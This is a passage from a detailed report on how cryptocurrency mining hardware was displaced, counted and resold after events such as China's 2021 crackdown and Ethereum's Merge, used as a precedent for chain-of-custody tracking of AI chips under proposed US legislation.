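# Cryptocurrency mining hardware flows as a precedent for AI chip resale

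## Mining hardware, the events that displaced it, and what an ownership record contains

Cryptocurrency miners run computers to secure a blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions, in exchange for newly issued coins. The two largest networks built on mining were Bitcoin, launched in 2009, and Ethereum, launched in 2015, and by the early 2020s their miners ran millions of machines. Since then, a government crackdown, a round of sanctions, a software upgrade and demand for AI data centres have each forced some owners to decide, often at short notice, whether to sell, ship or scrap their hardware. Their choices are a precedent for governments now trying to work out how to track AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, after the first buyers sell them.

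### How a mining machine earns money

Bitcoin runs on proof of work. A miner gathers pending transactions into a block, adds a reference to the previous block and an arbitrary number, and feeds a summary of all this through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length string nobody can predict. If the result falls below a target, the block joins the chain and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise the miner changes the number and tries again. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 49 mining firms, compares the process to a lottery in which each attempt is a ticket.

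The hashrate is the number of attempts per second. Engineers measure it in terahashes (TH/s, a trillion attempts per second), petahashes (PH/s, a thousand terahashes) and exahashes (EH/s, a thousand petahashes). At the end of 2024 the Bitcoin network ran at about 796 EH/s.

Adding machines does not produce more coins. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, Bitcoin's software resets the target so that a block still arrives about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. Since the last halving of the reward, in April 2024, each block has paid 3.125 new bitcoin plus a small amount in transaction fees. That comes to about 450 new coins a day for all miners together, and a machine's daily income is its slice of that fixed sum:

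(machine's hashrate ÷ network hashrate) × coins issued per day × coin price

At the end of 2024, with bitcoin at $93,390, this works out to roughly $53 a day for each petahash per second, a figure miners call the hashprice. The Cambridge report uses $54.3 for the same date, and fees probably explain most of the gap. Between January 2020 and December 2024, the hashprice fell 60% even though the bitcoin price rose about thirteenfold, because the difficulty of winning a block rose more than eightfold and two halvings cut the reward by three quarters.

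Miners pay for power out of this income, and power makes up 81% of the surveyed firms' cash costs. Efficiency is measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses to make a trillion attempts, so a petahash of machines rated at 30 J/TH draws 30 kilowatts. The Cambridge researchers calculated what miners have left per petahash per day at different power prices, with the hashprice held at $54.3. Dividing their figures gives the break-even prices in the last column.

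| Machine efficiency | Power at $40/MWh | Power at $60/MWh | Power at $80/MWh | Break-even power price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH (recent) | +$40 | +$33 | +$25 | about $151/MWh |
| 30 J/TH (top of the line in 2020) | +$25 | +$11 | −$3 | about $75/MWh |
| 45 J/TH (older) | +$11 | −$11 | −$32 | about $50/MWh |

The surveyed firms paid $20 to $65 per megawatt-hour for electricity, so on the same day and at the same coin price, a 45 J/TH machine loses money for some of them and earns a decent profit for others. This difference drives the second-hand market. When a machine is no longer profitable in one place, a buyer with cheaper power elsewhere can still run it at a profit and offer more than scrap value. Resale also tends to move old machines across borders as a result.

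The Cambridge report prices a Bitmain Antminer S21 Pro, a recent model, at $6,318, and its figures imply about 233 TH/s and 3.5 kilowatts per unit. At the end-2024 hashprice, the machine would gross just under $13 a day and use a little under $4 of electricity at the survey's median power price of $45 per megawatt-hour. It would earn back its purchase price in nearly two years if conditions stayed the same, though in practice they always change. Mining alone, it would win a block only about once in 65 years, so almost all miners join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' hashrate and shares out the rewards steadily.

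A used machine's value depends on the coin price, the power price and everyone else's hashrate, none of which the owner controls, and it can change within days. The machine can still have a long working life. In the Cambridge analysis, a hypothetical 30 J/TH machine running on $50/MWh power from 2020 through 2024 had margins that ranged from 91% of revenue to below 10%, but it never fell below break-even.

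### Graphics cards and single-purpose machines

Early bitcoin miners used ordinary computer processors. By October 2010 they had begun to move to GPUs, graphics chips built for video games that are also good at doing many calculations in parallel. The first ASICs reached customers in 2013, and GPUs soon became useless for mining bitcoin. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one job, which in a bitcoin machine is computing a hash function called SHA-256. It does that job far faster and with far less power than any general-purpose chip, but it cannot render a game or train a neural network. When mining becomes unprofitable, the owner can only switch the machine off and wait, sell it to a miner with cheaper power, or break it up for parts and metal.

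Ethereum's puzzle, by contrast, suited graphics cards, and GPUs supplied most of its hashrate until mining on the network ended. A card that stops mining can still be sold to gamers, designers and others who need a parallel processor, so demand outside mining puts a floor under its resale price. That versatility also makes used cards harder to trace, because they can end up in home computers. A used ASIC can only be mining, idle or in pieces, and if it is mining, it is probably connected to one of a few large pools.

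### Four displacements

- May to June 2021, China. On 21 May a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He stressed that the country would crack down on bitcoin mining and trading, according to Global Times' *China re-stresses crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading during high-level meeting* (2021). China had hosted about 65% of the world's bitcoin mining in April 2020, by a University of Cambridge estimate that Fortune (2021) cited. The statement stopped short of an outright ban, as the South China Morning Post pointed out, and gave no details of enforcement. On 3 June, The Block's *The challenge (and opportunity) for the bitcoin mining industry* (2021) still described miners as exploring their options, with foreign hosting sites standing to gain. The clampdown that followed caused a significant drop in Bitcoin's hashrate.
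- 20 April 2022, Russia. The U.S. Treasury (2022) imposed sanctions on BitRiver, a company that runs server farms in Russia and sells mining capacity to customers abroad. It was the first time the department had sanctioned a mining company.
- 15 September 2022, Ethereum. The network switched from proof of work to proof of stake, an event known as the Merge. Under proof of stake, participants lock up coins (32 ether, then worth about $50,000) as a pledge of good behaviour, and no computer has to guess at anything.
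- From about 2023, bitcoin sites. Some mining companies began to turn their buildings and power connections over to AI computing. The change started small: in June 2024 the firms in the Cambridge survey devoted under half of one percent of their power capacity to high-performance computing, the category that includes AI.

These events took different things away from miners. The Chinese crackdown stopped them from operating in China, but their machines could still earn bitcoin elsewhere. The machines that kept running earned more than before, because bitcoin's mining difficulty falls when many miners shut down. Displaced ASICs were therefore worth the cost of shipping.

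The Merge ended income from mining Ethereum everywhere at once. Before it, an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card grossed around $2.80 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022). On the day of the Merge, the site's testers got about $0.65 using the NiceHash mining software, which picked the most profitable algorithm left, while electricity for the card came to $0.80 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. According to a mining calculator, an owner who used the same algorithm to mine a coin called Ergo directly, with the card tuned to draw less power, might still have netted $0.70. Moving the card to another country would have saved some of the power cost but brought back none of the lost revenue. The owners of the mining cards, which Tom's Hardware guessed numbered up to 20 million, therefore had far more reason to look for buyers outside mining.

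The BitRiver sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the company without a licence, but did not directly move any machines. According to the U.S. Treasury, BitRiver had shifted legal ownership of its assets to a Swiss holding company in 2021. The Treasury sanctioned both that company and ten Russian subsidiaries. An observer who knew only the legal owner would have wrongly placed the equipment in Switzerland.

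When a bitcoin mining site converts fully to AI, its ASICs lose their power connection even if they are still profitable, because they cannot do the new work. A megawatt-hour can bring in substantially more revenue in high-performance computing than in bitcoin mining, although the equipment costs far more to buy.

### What a custody record holds

A chain-of-custody record logs who has held an item, where and from when, through every transfer. Each entry needs at least five fields: serial number, holder, place, date and previous holder. The serial number identifies one physical machine, which an invoice for "200 units" does not. The holder is whoever has the machine in hand or on their premises, and may not be its legal owner, as BitRiver's Swiss parent shows. The date is needed because machines move. The previous holder lets an investigator trace a machine from its current location back to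 the factory and find any gaps in the record.

If a machine goes from its manufacturer to a mining farm, then to a broker, then to a buyer abroad who plugs it in, a full record has four entries. If the broker's entry is missing, the machine can still be found, but the buyer's entry names a previous holder who has no entry. This gap shows that something happened between the farm and the buyer, and that there is someone to ask about it. A list of only present holders has no such gaps, because each sale overwrites the evidence of the previous one.

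Researchers in AI governance want a record of this kind for accelerators because hardware is easier to track than data or algorithms. Only a few firms can make the chips, and training the most capable models takes a great many of them. American legislators are more narrowly concerned with chips that leave the country legally and are then diverted. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but an export licence governs the destination on the day of sale. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists diversion, theft and smuggling among its reasons. It would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported AI chips, including the location and current end-user of each.

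Those two items, with the chip's identity, cover three of the five fields. The text includes neither a date nor a previous holder. The department could add them or keep its old entries, but the bill requires neither, and the record itself is optional. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026 for the annual defence bill, repeats the same two items. It would, however, let the department compel anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale or distribution to supply them, not only holders of export licences. At the start of December 2026, it was still undecided whether any of this would become law. The measure was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported, and Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips, according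 to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Mining hardware went through its upheavals with no comprehensive record of this sort, so what happened has to be pieced together from other traces. Three questions apply to each episode:

1. How fast did the hardware change hands? A register with a reporting deadline of a month is of little use if a fleet can disperse in a week.
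2. How far did it move? A sale to a neighbour and a sale to another continent leave different traces, and only one of them passes through customs.
3. Who could have said where it was? This means at the time, and for particular machines. Makers, hosts, lenders, shippers and pool operators each knew something.

The third question, where a machine is, is the hardest to answer for bitcoin machines because the network does not record their location. A machine connects to its pool's server, and only the pool operator can infer where the machine is. Everyone else can see only the server's location, which may be far away. Estimates vary widely even for the United States, where mining is most open. Cambridge Judge Business School put 75% of its survey respondents' activity there in mid-2024, but warned that American firms were over-represented and cited another estimate of 36%.

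## How many graphics cards mined Ethereum, and where their computing power went

Nobody counted the graphics cards that mined Ethereum. Some ran in warehouses and many in people's homes, and their owners didn't have to report them. Most estimates of the total start from the difficulty of Ethereum's mining puzzle, which was always public.

Ethereum adjusted its difficulty, the average number of guesses needed to find a block, so that a block arrived about every 13 seconds. Nobody can measure the network's hashrate directly, as McDonald noted in *Ethereum Emissions* (2021), but dividing difficulty by block time gives a close estimate. The last mined block, at 06:42:42 GMT on 15 September 2022, had a difficulty of about 11.06 quadrillion, according to block data reproduced in Kapengut and Mizrach's *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022). Dividing that by 13 seconds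 gives 850 TH/s. Published hashrates for the preceding days are slightly higher, from 874 to 900 TH/s, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the next step.

### From hashrate to cards

Dividing this computing power by the speed of a graphics card gives an equivalent number of cards. Tom's Hardware equated 900 TH/s with roughly 9.5 million Nvidia RTX 3080s, among the fastest mining cards of the time. Its *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021) reports a measured speed of 93.9 megahashes per second (MH/s, a million attempts each second) for a tuned 3080. Dividing 900 million MH/s by that speed gives 9.6 million cards.

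The site guessed that the true number was closer to 20 million because many miners ran slower and older cards, but it did not say which cards. Twenty million cards would have to average 45 MH/s each, slightly less than an RTX 3060's rate. On 17 September, the blog post *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) stated the estimate as fact.

The number of cards needed to reach 900 TH/s depends heavily on the model. Each count below is the number required if everyone had owned that model. The speeds are Tom's Hardware's measurements, except for the AMD RX 590's, which comes from *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of mining's carbon emissions.

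| If every card were a... | Speed (MH/s) | Cards needed for 900 TH/s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 106.5 | 8.5 million |
| RTX 3080 | 93.9 | 9.6 million |
| RTX 3070 | 61.3 | 14.7 million |
| RTX 3060 | 48.6 | 18.5 million |
| RX 6600 XT | 32 | 28.1 million |
| RX 590 | 27.3 | 33.0 million |

An estimate that assumes a "50/50 mix" of graphics cards needs to specify whether the split is by number of cards or by hashrate. If RTX 3080s and RX 590s each made up half of the cards, the fleet would total about 15 million. If each model supplied half of the hashrate, the total would be 21 million, because it takes more than three RX 590s to match one RTX 3080.

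Each card had to hold in memory a file that grew with the chain. By 2021 the file no longer fit on cards with 4 GB or less, which limited how old the cards could be. But Nvidia sold "Lite Hash Rate" versions of its newer cards that mined at about half speed, or around 70% of full speed with later software, so even a fleet of recent cards could have been slower than expected from the model names.

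To find out which cards miners were really using, McDonald collected about 200,000 worker IDs a day from Nanopool, a mining pool, in October and November 2021. A worker is one mining computer, and its owner chooses its name. Most names were gibberish, but around 8,000 mentioned hardware, as in "rig5ubuntu1080*6", presumably six GTX 1080s. These names probably over-represent small operations, but they indicated a wide mix of old and new cards. Statistics from HiveOS, a program for monitoring mining rigs, showed a similar mix. In November 2021 the RX 580, a close relative of the RX 590, made up a third of the AMD cards that HiveOS tracked.

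His data also allow a rough check on the 20 million figure. The median card in more than 9,000 user-submitted benchmarks drew 109 watts. At 0.38 MH/s per watt, the efficiency McDonald calculated for the Nanopool workers, such a card makes about 41 MH/s, which implies a fleet of about 22 million. The lower efficiency of the HiveOS sample gives 25 million, and the typical efficiency of benchmarked hardware at the time of the Merge gives 17 million. The fleet would be smaller if miners used faster cards, and some Nanopool data suggest they did. Many workers clustered around 550 MH/s, which McDonald read as rigs with six cards. Each card would then have to run at 92 MH/s, the speed of an RTX 3080, and workers above 350 MH/s supplied about three quarters of the pool's hashrate. But nine RTX 3070s would also produce 550 MH/s, so the cluster does not show which cards the rigs used.

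ASICs also complicate the count, because a few companies had built them to mine Ethereum. In July 2022 Bitmain released the Antminer E9, which it said could do the work of 25 RTX 3080s, according to the mining pool 2Miners (2022). If such machines had supplied 5% of the network's hashrate, about 19,000 of them would have done the work of a million average cards. Their actual share is unknown. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which modelled Ethereum's electricity use from a list of almost 100 mining devices, gave every profitable model equal weight because it could find no reliable data on market shares.

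The number of cards can also be estimated from sales, without using hashrate. Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards between late 2020 and early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides that sum by $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021, and gets 14.2 million cards. The result depends heavily on the price, and it leaves out the cards miners already owned when the boom began. With those added, 20 million looks reasonable, though a range of 15 to 25 million is easier to defend than any single figure. Nothing published would narrow that range much.

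### What the other coins could pay for

Owners of graphics cards that can no longer mine Ethereum can switch them easily, and at almost no cost, to another coin that uses a similar puzzle. The largest of these was Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and still runs on proof of work. Ravencoin and Ergo were smaller. But on these coins, as on Bitcoin, each new miner reduces the others' share of a roughly fixed daily payout.

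A week before the Merge, the mining company Luxor forecast how much hashrate other coins could absorb. Harper and Vera (2022) assumed in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* that the average mining machine used 2.55 joules per megahash and that power cost $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, one TH/s of Ethereum-type hashrate draws 2.55 megawatts and costs about $3,670 a day to run. Dividing a coin's daily payout by that cost gives the total hashrate, in TH/s, at which an average miner breaks even on power.

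Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo together could absorb another 139 TH/s, or 15.9% of Ethereum's 874 TH/s. The other coins in the analysis could absorb 0.7 TH/s combined. That left 734 TH/s, 84% of Ethereum's total, beyond what these coins could take.

Ethereum Classic paid its miners far less than Ethereum had. Harper and Vera calculated that an Ethereum Classic miner with average hardware and power at $0.03 per kilowatt-hour could stay profitable until the coin's hashrate reached 282 TH/s. This implies that the coin paid its miners a total of about $520,000 a day. Kapengut and Mizrach estimated that Ethereum's miners earned $20.7 million a day in the month before the Merge, about forty times as much.

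### Measuring the migration

In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023), Kiffer, Skorik and two colleagues at ETH Zurich measured where Ethereum's computing power went. They looked up the hashrates of the 100 largest proof-of-work coins around the date of the Merge and selected the coins whose hashrate visibly jumped. They also included EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two copies of the Ethereum chain that continued to use mining after the original stopped.

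Hashrates on different coins cannot be compared directly, because one guess at Ergo's puzzle takes a different amount of work from one at Ethereum's. The researchers therefore compared the speed of 12 popular mining cards on each coin's algorithm with their speed on Ethash, Ethereum's algorithm. An RTX 3090, for example, makes 2.27 times as many guesses per second on Ergo as on Ethereum. Dividing Ergo's hashrate by a ratio like this gives the Ethereum hashrate the same cards would have produced.

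The factor varies by card, and nobody knows which cards moved to which coin. The researchers used the median of the 12 cards for a central estimate. For a minimum, they used the highest factor, which assumes that the cards best suited to each coin were the ones that moved to it. The figures below are in TH/s.

| Coin | 7 September | 15 September | Factor (median / highest) | Gain in Ethereum terms (median / minimum) |
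|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.7 | 308.0 | 1.00 / 1.14 | 258 / 227 |
| Ergo | 26.1 | 149.4 | 1.94 / 2.45 | 64 / 50 |
| EthereumPoW | none | 46.2 | 1 | 46 / 46 |
| Ravencoin | 3.8 | 18.8 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 31 / 22 |
| Ethereum Fair | none | 5.9 | 1 | 6 / 6 |
| Other coins | | | | 13 / 7 |
| Total | | | | 418 / 358 |

The total gain in hashrate was at least 41% of Ethereum's 874 TH/s on 7 September, with a median estimate of 48%. Ethereum Classic alone took in a quarter of Ethereum's former hashrate.

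To follow the hashrate after that day, the researchers collected every block of Ethereum and the five main refuge coins from 1 September 2022 to 1 March 2023. For each block they recorded the time, the difficulty, the miner's address, and the reward and fees, and they added hourly coin prices. They then calculated each network's hashrate as a running average:

hashrate = (sum of the difficulties of all blocks found in the past hour ÷ 3,600 seconds) ÷ conversion factor

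The paper prints the factor as a multiplier, but its results can only be reproduced by dividing by it. Mining websites usually estimate a network's computing power by dividing the current difficulty by the time a block is supposed to take. This works while the network is stable but is inaccurate when many miners join or leave quickly, because the difficulty takes time to adjust. Counting the blocks miners found in an hour avoids this problem.

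The estimate of "at least" 41% assumes that every newcomer to these coins came from Ethereum, but some may not have. The coins' prices had risen sharply, which gave other graphics card owners a reason to start mining them. K33's *Ethereum miners are migrating to Ethereum Classic* reports that Ethereum Classic's price was up 171% since July. The estimate is just as likely to be wrong in the other direction, because some Ethereum miners had moved before the 7 September baseline. Ergo's hashrate had roughly tripled since 2 August, judging from the growth figures in The Defiant's *ETC Hashrate Surges*.

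### How long the refuge lasted

On the first day, more than two and a half times as much computing power moved to the coins as Luxor had thought they could support, and miners immediately lost money. Ethereum Classic's hashrate rose to 308 TH/s, above the 282 TH/s at which mining becomes unprofitable even with average machines and power at three cents per kilowatt-hour. In The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022), Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, said that even new hardware with power below three cents was losing money there. He estimated that 20% to 30% of miners had already shut down.

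Kapengut and Mizrach report that mining rewards fell by about 84% on Ethereum Classic and 97% on Ravencoin within a day. Crowding explains all of the Ethereum Classic drop, since a hashrate 6.2 times as high leaves each miner 16% of the previous income. On Ravencoin, the hashrate increase in the ETH Zurich table would account for a drop of only 80%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a falling coin price. The Block, using data from the monitoring site Minerstat, reported a larger drop of 98% for Ethereum Classic, from an average of 58 cents to just over one cent. That figure compares a 24-hour average with the latest few hours, when crowding was probably at its peak.

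After that, hashrate drained away, quickly at first and then slowly. Figures from three sources trace the decline.

| When | Ethereum's former hashrate still mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | at least 41% (median 48%) | Kiffer and colleagues |
| The following days | less than a third | Haig |
| A week before mid-October | 24.9% | Tracker quoted by DSHR's Blog |
| Mid-October | 23.3% | Tracker quoted by DSHR's Blog |
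| 1 March 2023 | at least 12% (median 14%) | Kiffer and colleagues |

The "less than a third" figure comes from Haig's *Proof of Work Mining Craters After Ethereum's Merge*, and the October figures come from a tracker quoted in DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022). The tracker uses the word "miners", but its percentages must refer to hashrate, because they fell by 1.6 points in a week when, by its count, owners shut down the equivalent of 232,000 RTX 3070s. That many cards produce about 14 TH/s, or 1.6% of Ethereum's old total.

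Luxor's forecast was therefore wrong on the day of the Merge but close over the long run. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, a follow-up article after the Merge, Harper expected 16% of the hardware to settle on other coins "over the long-term". Five and a half months later, 12% to 14% of the hashrate was there. The forecast described the eventual economic outcome, but it could not account for how cheaply miners could try other coins first.

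The ETH Zurich group also tracked miners' income, measured in dollars of rewards and fees per unit of Ethereum-equivalent work. After the Merge, it was 87.7% lower than it had been on Ethereum. A few miners collected large rewards while difficulty was still very low, for 25 hours on EthereumPoW and two hours on Ethereum Fair. Ergo's difficulty shot up when large miners arrived, then fell so slowly that mining stayed unprofitable for long periods, until the developers changed the rule for adjusting it.

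An 87.7% fall in income was enough to make an average machine unprofitable. Ethereum's miners had been earning about $24,000 a day per TH/s, going by Kapengut and Mizrach's income figure. An eighth of that is roughly $2,900, less than the $3,670 a day per TH/s that Luxor's average machine costs to run at six cents per kilowatt-hour. The break-even power price is just below five cents, which is cheap for a company and lower than most households can get. This is consistent with DSHR's Blog's tracker, which in October showed no coin worth mining at ten cents, and only 14% of the remaining activity on profitable coins at five cents.

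Kiffer and colleagues searched miners' forums for reasons why some miners stayed. Some were speculating on a recovery in prices, some mined out of conviction, and some wanted the heat. One wrote that rigs running at a loss still warmed the workshop for less than propane.

The 12% probably overstates the share of graphics cards that kept mining, because ASICs were more likely to continue. They use less power per guess and can mine Ethereum Classic without modification. Harper and Vera calculated that an ASIC rated at 1.57 joules per megahash, with electricity at three cents per kilowatt-hour, could stay profitable until Ethereum Classic's hashrate reached 460 TH/s. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge* reported that at least one company running ASICs on Ethereum, BIT Mining, had raised the possibility of moving them to Ethereum Classic. Even if graphics cards supplied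 all the remaining hashrate, 12% of Ethereum's hashrate amounts to about 1.1 million RTX 3080s or 2.3 million average cards.

Some of the sites that had housed the cards stayed in business after owners plugged idle bitcoin ASICs into the freed racks. Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose by 13.6% in a single two-week adjustment in the autumn, its largest rise since May, and Ethan Vera estimated that about 4% of bitcoin's computing power had moved over from Ethereum operations in two weeks. DSHR's Blog attributes all of a 20% rise in bitcoin's hashrate to the freed power, which is too much, since analysts quoted on the same page also pointed to cooler weather, which left miners with fewer power cuts. Even a shift of the size Vera estimated makes hardware harder to trace, because a site that swapped its graphics cards for ASICs still looked like a mine from outside and drew power like one, although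 the cards had gone elsewhere.

### What hashrate cannot show

Hashrate supplies only one of the five fields in a custody record, the date. It is a sum over anonymous machines, so it doesn't change when one miner sells cards to another, even across a border, once the buyer has plugged them in.

Mining pools had somewhat more information. Kapengut and Mizrach found that ten addresses collected nearly four fifths of Ethereum's blocks in the month before the Merge, and that nine of the ten belonged to known pools. Some pools stamped each block with the name of the server that had received it. McDonald used those names to assign 42% of all blocks to broad regions such as Western Europe, and for most of the rest he relied on where each pool was known to operate. A pool could see a worker's name and how fast it was guessing, but it had no serial numbers for the cards and no proof of who owned them.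 The pools' information became less complete after the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues found that the largest pre-Merge pools accounted for a much smaller share of the hashrate on the refuge coins.

When a card stops mining, the hashrate falls by the same amount whether the card ends up in a gaming computer, a workstation, storage or a shredder. Kiffer and colleagues write that at most 88% of Ethereum's hashrate had "left the ecosystem" by March 2023, and their method can't establish more than that. In an article written in the days after the Merge, Harper predicted that industrial miners would use some cards for high-performance computing, while home miners would sell or scrap theirs.

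The date a card stopped mining also doesn't show when it was sold. Just before the Merge, Ethereum's hashrate was already 18.6% below the record it had set a few months earlier. That was a drop of about 200 TH/s, equivalent to more than four million cards at 45 MH/s each. Harper knew of many miners who had sold their rigs over the summer to get ahead of the rush, and used prices had been falling all year. The hashrate fell less than observers expected in the final days, according to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022), so many other owners kept mining until the last block and only then had to decide what to do.

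If the fleet had 20 million cards, about 17 million had stopped mining by the following March. Only the few public companies among their owners had to account to shareholders for their hardware. Two of these, HIVE and Hut 8, said they would use cards for AI and other computing.

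## How miners' graphics cards were resold and reused

Many miners sold their graphics cards well before the Merge. Ethereum's developers had been working on the switch since 2016 and had postponed it several times, so in early 2022 miners had to guess how much longer their cards would earn anything, while the cards were losing value. Nobody added up the sales, so prices are the best evidence of when owners sold.

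### When miners sold

Graphics card prices first slid more than a year before the Merge. After China's crackdown on mining, Ethereum's hashprice fell 47% from May to June 2021. Harper found that the RTX 3080's price fell 11% in June and another 16% in July. Prices seem to have recovered by the end of that year, but they then fell steadily until the Merge.

Bitpro Consulting, a dealer in used cards, tracks its selling prices for more than 40 models. The average fell 40% in 19 weeks, from $760 on 5 December 2021 to $453 on 17 April 2022, according to The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*. For the RTX 3080, Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, collected prices of unopened cards on the resale site StockX, and Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* gives average prices from eBay.

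| When | RTX 3080 price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $699 | Nvidia's launch price |
| June to August 2021 | $1,661 | Unopened cards on StockX |
| 5 December 2021 | $1,942 | Bitpro |
| 17 April 2022 | $1,082 | Bitpro |
| August 2022 | $665 | eBay average |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | eBay average |

Harper reports that prices fell 60% for the RTX 3070 and 3080 and 61% for the 3090 between August 2021 and August 2022. Given that fall, the 3080's August 2022 eBay price implies a price of about $1,660 a year earlier, almost exactly the StockX figure, even though eBay and StockX sales are of different kinds.

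Bitpro's chief executive, Mark D'Aria, told The Block that anyone still holding cards that spring should have sold them on 1 January. He estimated that an RTX 3080 lost about $6.50 in resale value a day between December and April, and said the average owner was losing money even after counting the coins their card had mined. Some miners had already sold, others were waiting, and a few were still buying.

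Ethereum's hashrate rose by 107 TH/s between 1 January and 2 May 2022, which is the output of about 2.4 million cards at 45 MH/s each. Miners must therefore have bought more cards than they sold, and many of the cards sold in those months probably went from one miner to another. Cards left the network in large numbers only over the summer, when the hashrate dropped well below its record.

That spring, Ethan Vera of Luxor estimated that the graphics cards mining Ethereum were worth about $10.3 billion. By September, Luxor's estimate had fallen 30% to $7.19 billion, partly because fewer cards were still mining.

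### What set the price of a card

D'Aria and Vera disagreed about why prices were falling. D'Aria thought miners had "completely" controlled the market in 2021 and were now leaving it. He pointed out that expensive cards, which few gamers would have bought at those prices, were losing value slightly faster than cheap ones. Vera put more weight on recovering supply chains and weak demand from other buyers.

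Wilson's study bears on this, though it covers an earlier period. It starts from a simple model with two kinds of buyer. If a miner is the highest bidder for a card, the price should equal the income the miner expects from it:

card price = ether earned per unit of hashrate per day × card's hashrate × price of ether × days of mining

A card's price follows the price of ether when a miner is the highest bidder, but if a gamer outbids the miner, it depends on what the card is worth to the gamer. Miners want the cheapest hashrate they can get, so Wilson predicted that only the cards with the lowest price per MH/s would have prices that followed ether.

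The test used daily StockX prices for four of Nvidia's own-brand cards from 3 June to 1 September 2021, and Wilson later extended the data to 4 December. The third and fourth columns below show the change in a card's price associated with a 1% rise in the price of ether on the same day.

| Card | Price per MH/s | June to September | June to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $16.97 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
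| RTX 3060 Ti | $17.05 | 0.19% | 0.03% (not significant) |
| RTX 3070 | $17.85 | 0.05% (not significant) | 0.03% (not significant) |
| RTX 3090 | $19.05 | 0.08% (not significant) | 0.04% (not significant) |

The prices of the two cheapest sources of hashrate followed the price of ether, as predicted, but only weakly. Under the model, a card whose price miners set should gain 1% when ether gains 1%. The 3080 gained only about 0.2%, and movements in ether explain less than 8% of the variation in the card's daily price. This may be because resale prices take more than a day to adjust.

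Wilson attributes the weaker link in the longer sample to the approaching end of mining. That is plausible, but the model produces this effect only if it includes a term for the card's resale value. Without that term, a shorter mining period lowers the price of a card, but a 1% rise in ether should still raise that price by 1%. If the buyer also expects to sell the card to a gamer afterwards, more of the price comes from resale as the mining period shrinks, so ether matters less.

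Wilson's row for the 3060 Ti also looks wrong, because it lists almost the same hashrate as the 3070 but only three quarters of the daily revenue. The revenue figure may be for the Lite Hash Rate version. If the StockX sales were of that version too, the 3060 Ti was the most expensive source of hashrate in the sample, at around $22 per MH/s, and the prediction loses half of its support.

### Nvidia's attempt to separate the buyers

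In 2021 Nvidia tried to get miners and gamers to buy different products. It put the Lite Hash Rate limits on new gaming cards, first the RTX 3060 and then most of the range. It also launched mining-only cards called CMP, for Cryptocurrency Mining Processor, which gamers couldn't use because they had no video output. Miners found ways around the Lite Hash Rate limits in software.

Even a card with limited mining performance could lose value when miners withdrew. In Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, a Shanghai merchant describes a customer who paid 9,400 yuan for an RTX 3080 in late 2021 and had to sell it for less than half that, although the model was unsuitable for mining.

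Buyers of a used CMP card could tell from its model name that it had been used for mining, which they could not tell with a used gaming card. Nvidia probably did not intend this effect on resale. After the Merge, owners of CMP cards could not sell them to gamers and needed buyers who wanted them for computing work. TechPowerUp reproduced a press release from Amulet Hotkey, a supplier of the Canadian mining company Hut 8, about a server that holds either four CMP cards or four Nvidia A100s, which are AI accelerators. A miner with these servers could replace the mining cards with AI chips and keep the rest of the hardware.

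### Where the cards were sold

Auction sites were the most visible channel. Tom's Hardware recorded eBay prices and sales for 38 models in the first two weeks of September 2022, and the sales add up to about 5,300 cards. The best sellers were the RTX 3070, with 616 sold at an average of $430, and the RTX 3060 Ti, with 479 at $390.

The counted eBay sales are tiny next to the roughly 17 million cards that stopped mining by the following March, if the fleet numbered 20 million. At that pace, selling them all on eBay would take more than 120 years. The count leaves out old models such as the RX 580, which many miners owned, and it ends just before the Merge, when many owners were still mining. But even if eBay's real sales were ten times higher, selling the cards would take more than 12 years. Most of them either changed hands some other way or stayed with their owners.

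Dealers such as Bitpro were an alternative suited to miners with many cards to sell. In China, miners had bought much of their hardware over the counter. Peng, a graphics card merchant in Shanghai's Buy Now market, told Cao that at the peak people from mining companies "just walked in the stores with cash" and took every card in stock. A shop that sells this way doesn't know who its customers are, so the ownership record ends at the first sale, before the cards are used for mining.

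eBay has the date of each sale, the buyer's and seller's accounts, and a delivery address, which covers most of a custody entry. But without the card's serial number, nobody can match one sale to the next. Some of the sales may also never have been completed, since buyers and sellers on eBay sometimes cancel. StockX had the best opportunity to keep a proper record, because it takes possession of every item and checks it before sending it on. Its staff could have logged each card's serial number. However, StockX dealt only in unused cards, so it would have recorded the start of a card's history at most.

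### What a buyer could find out

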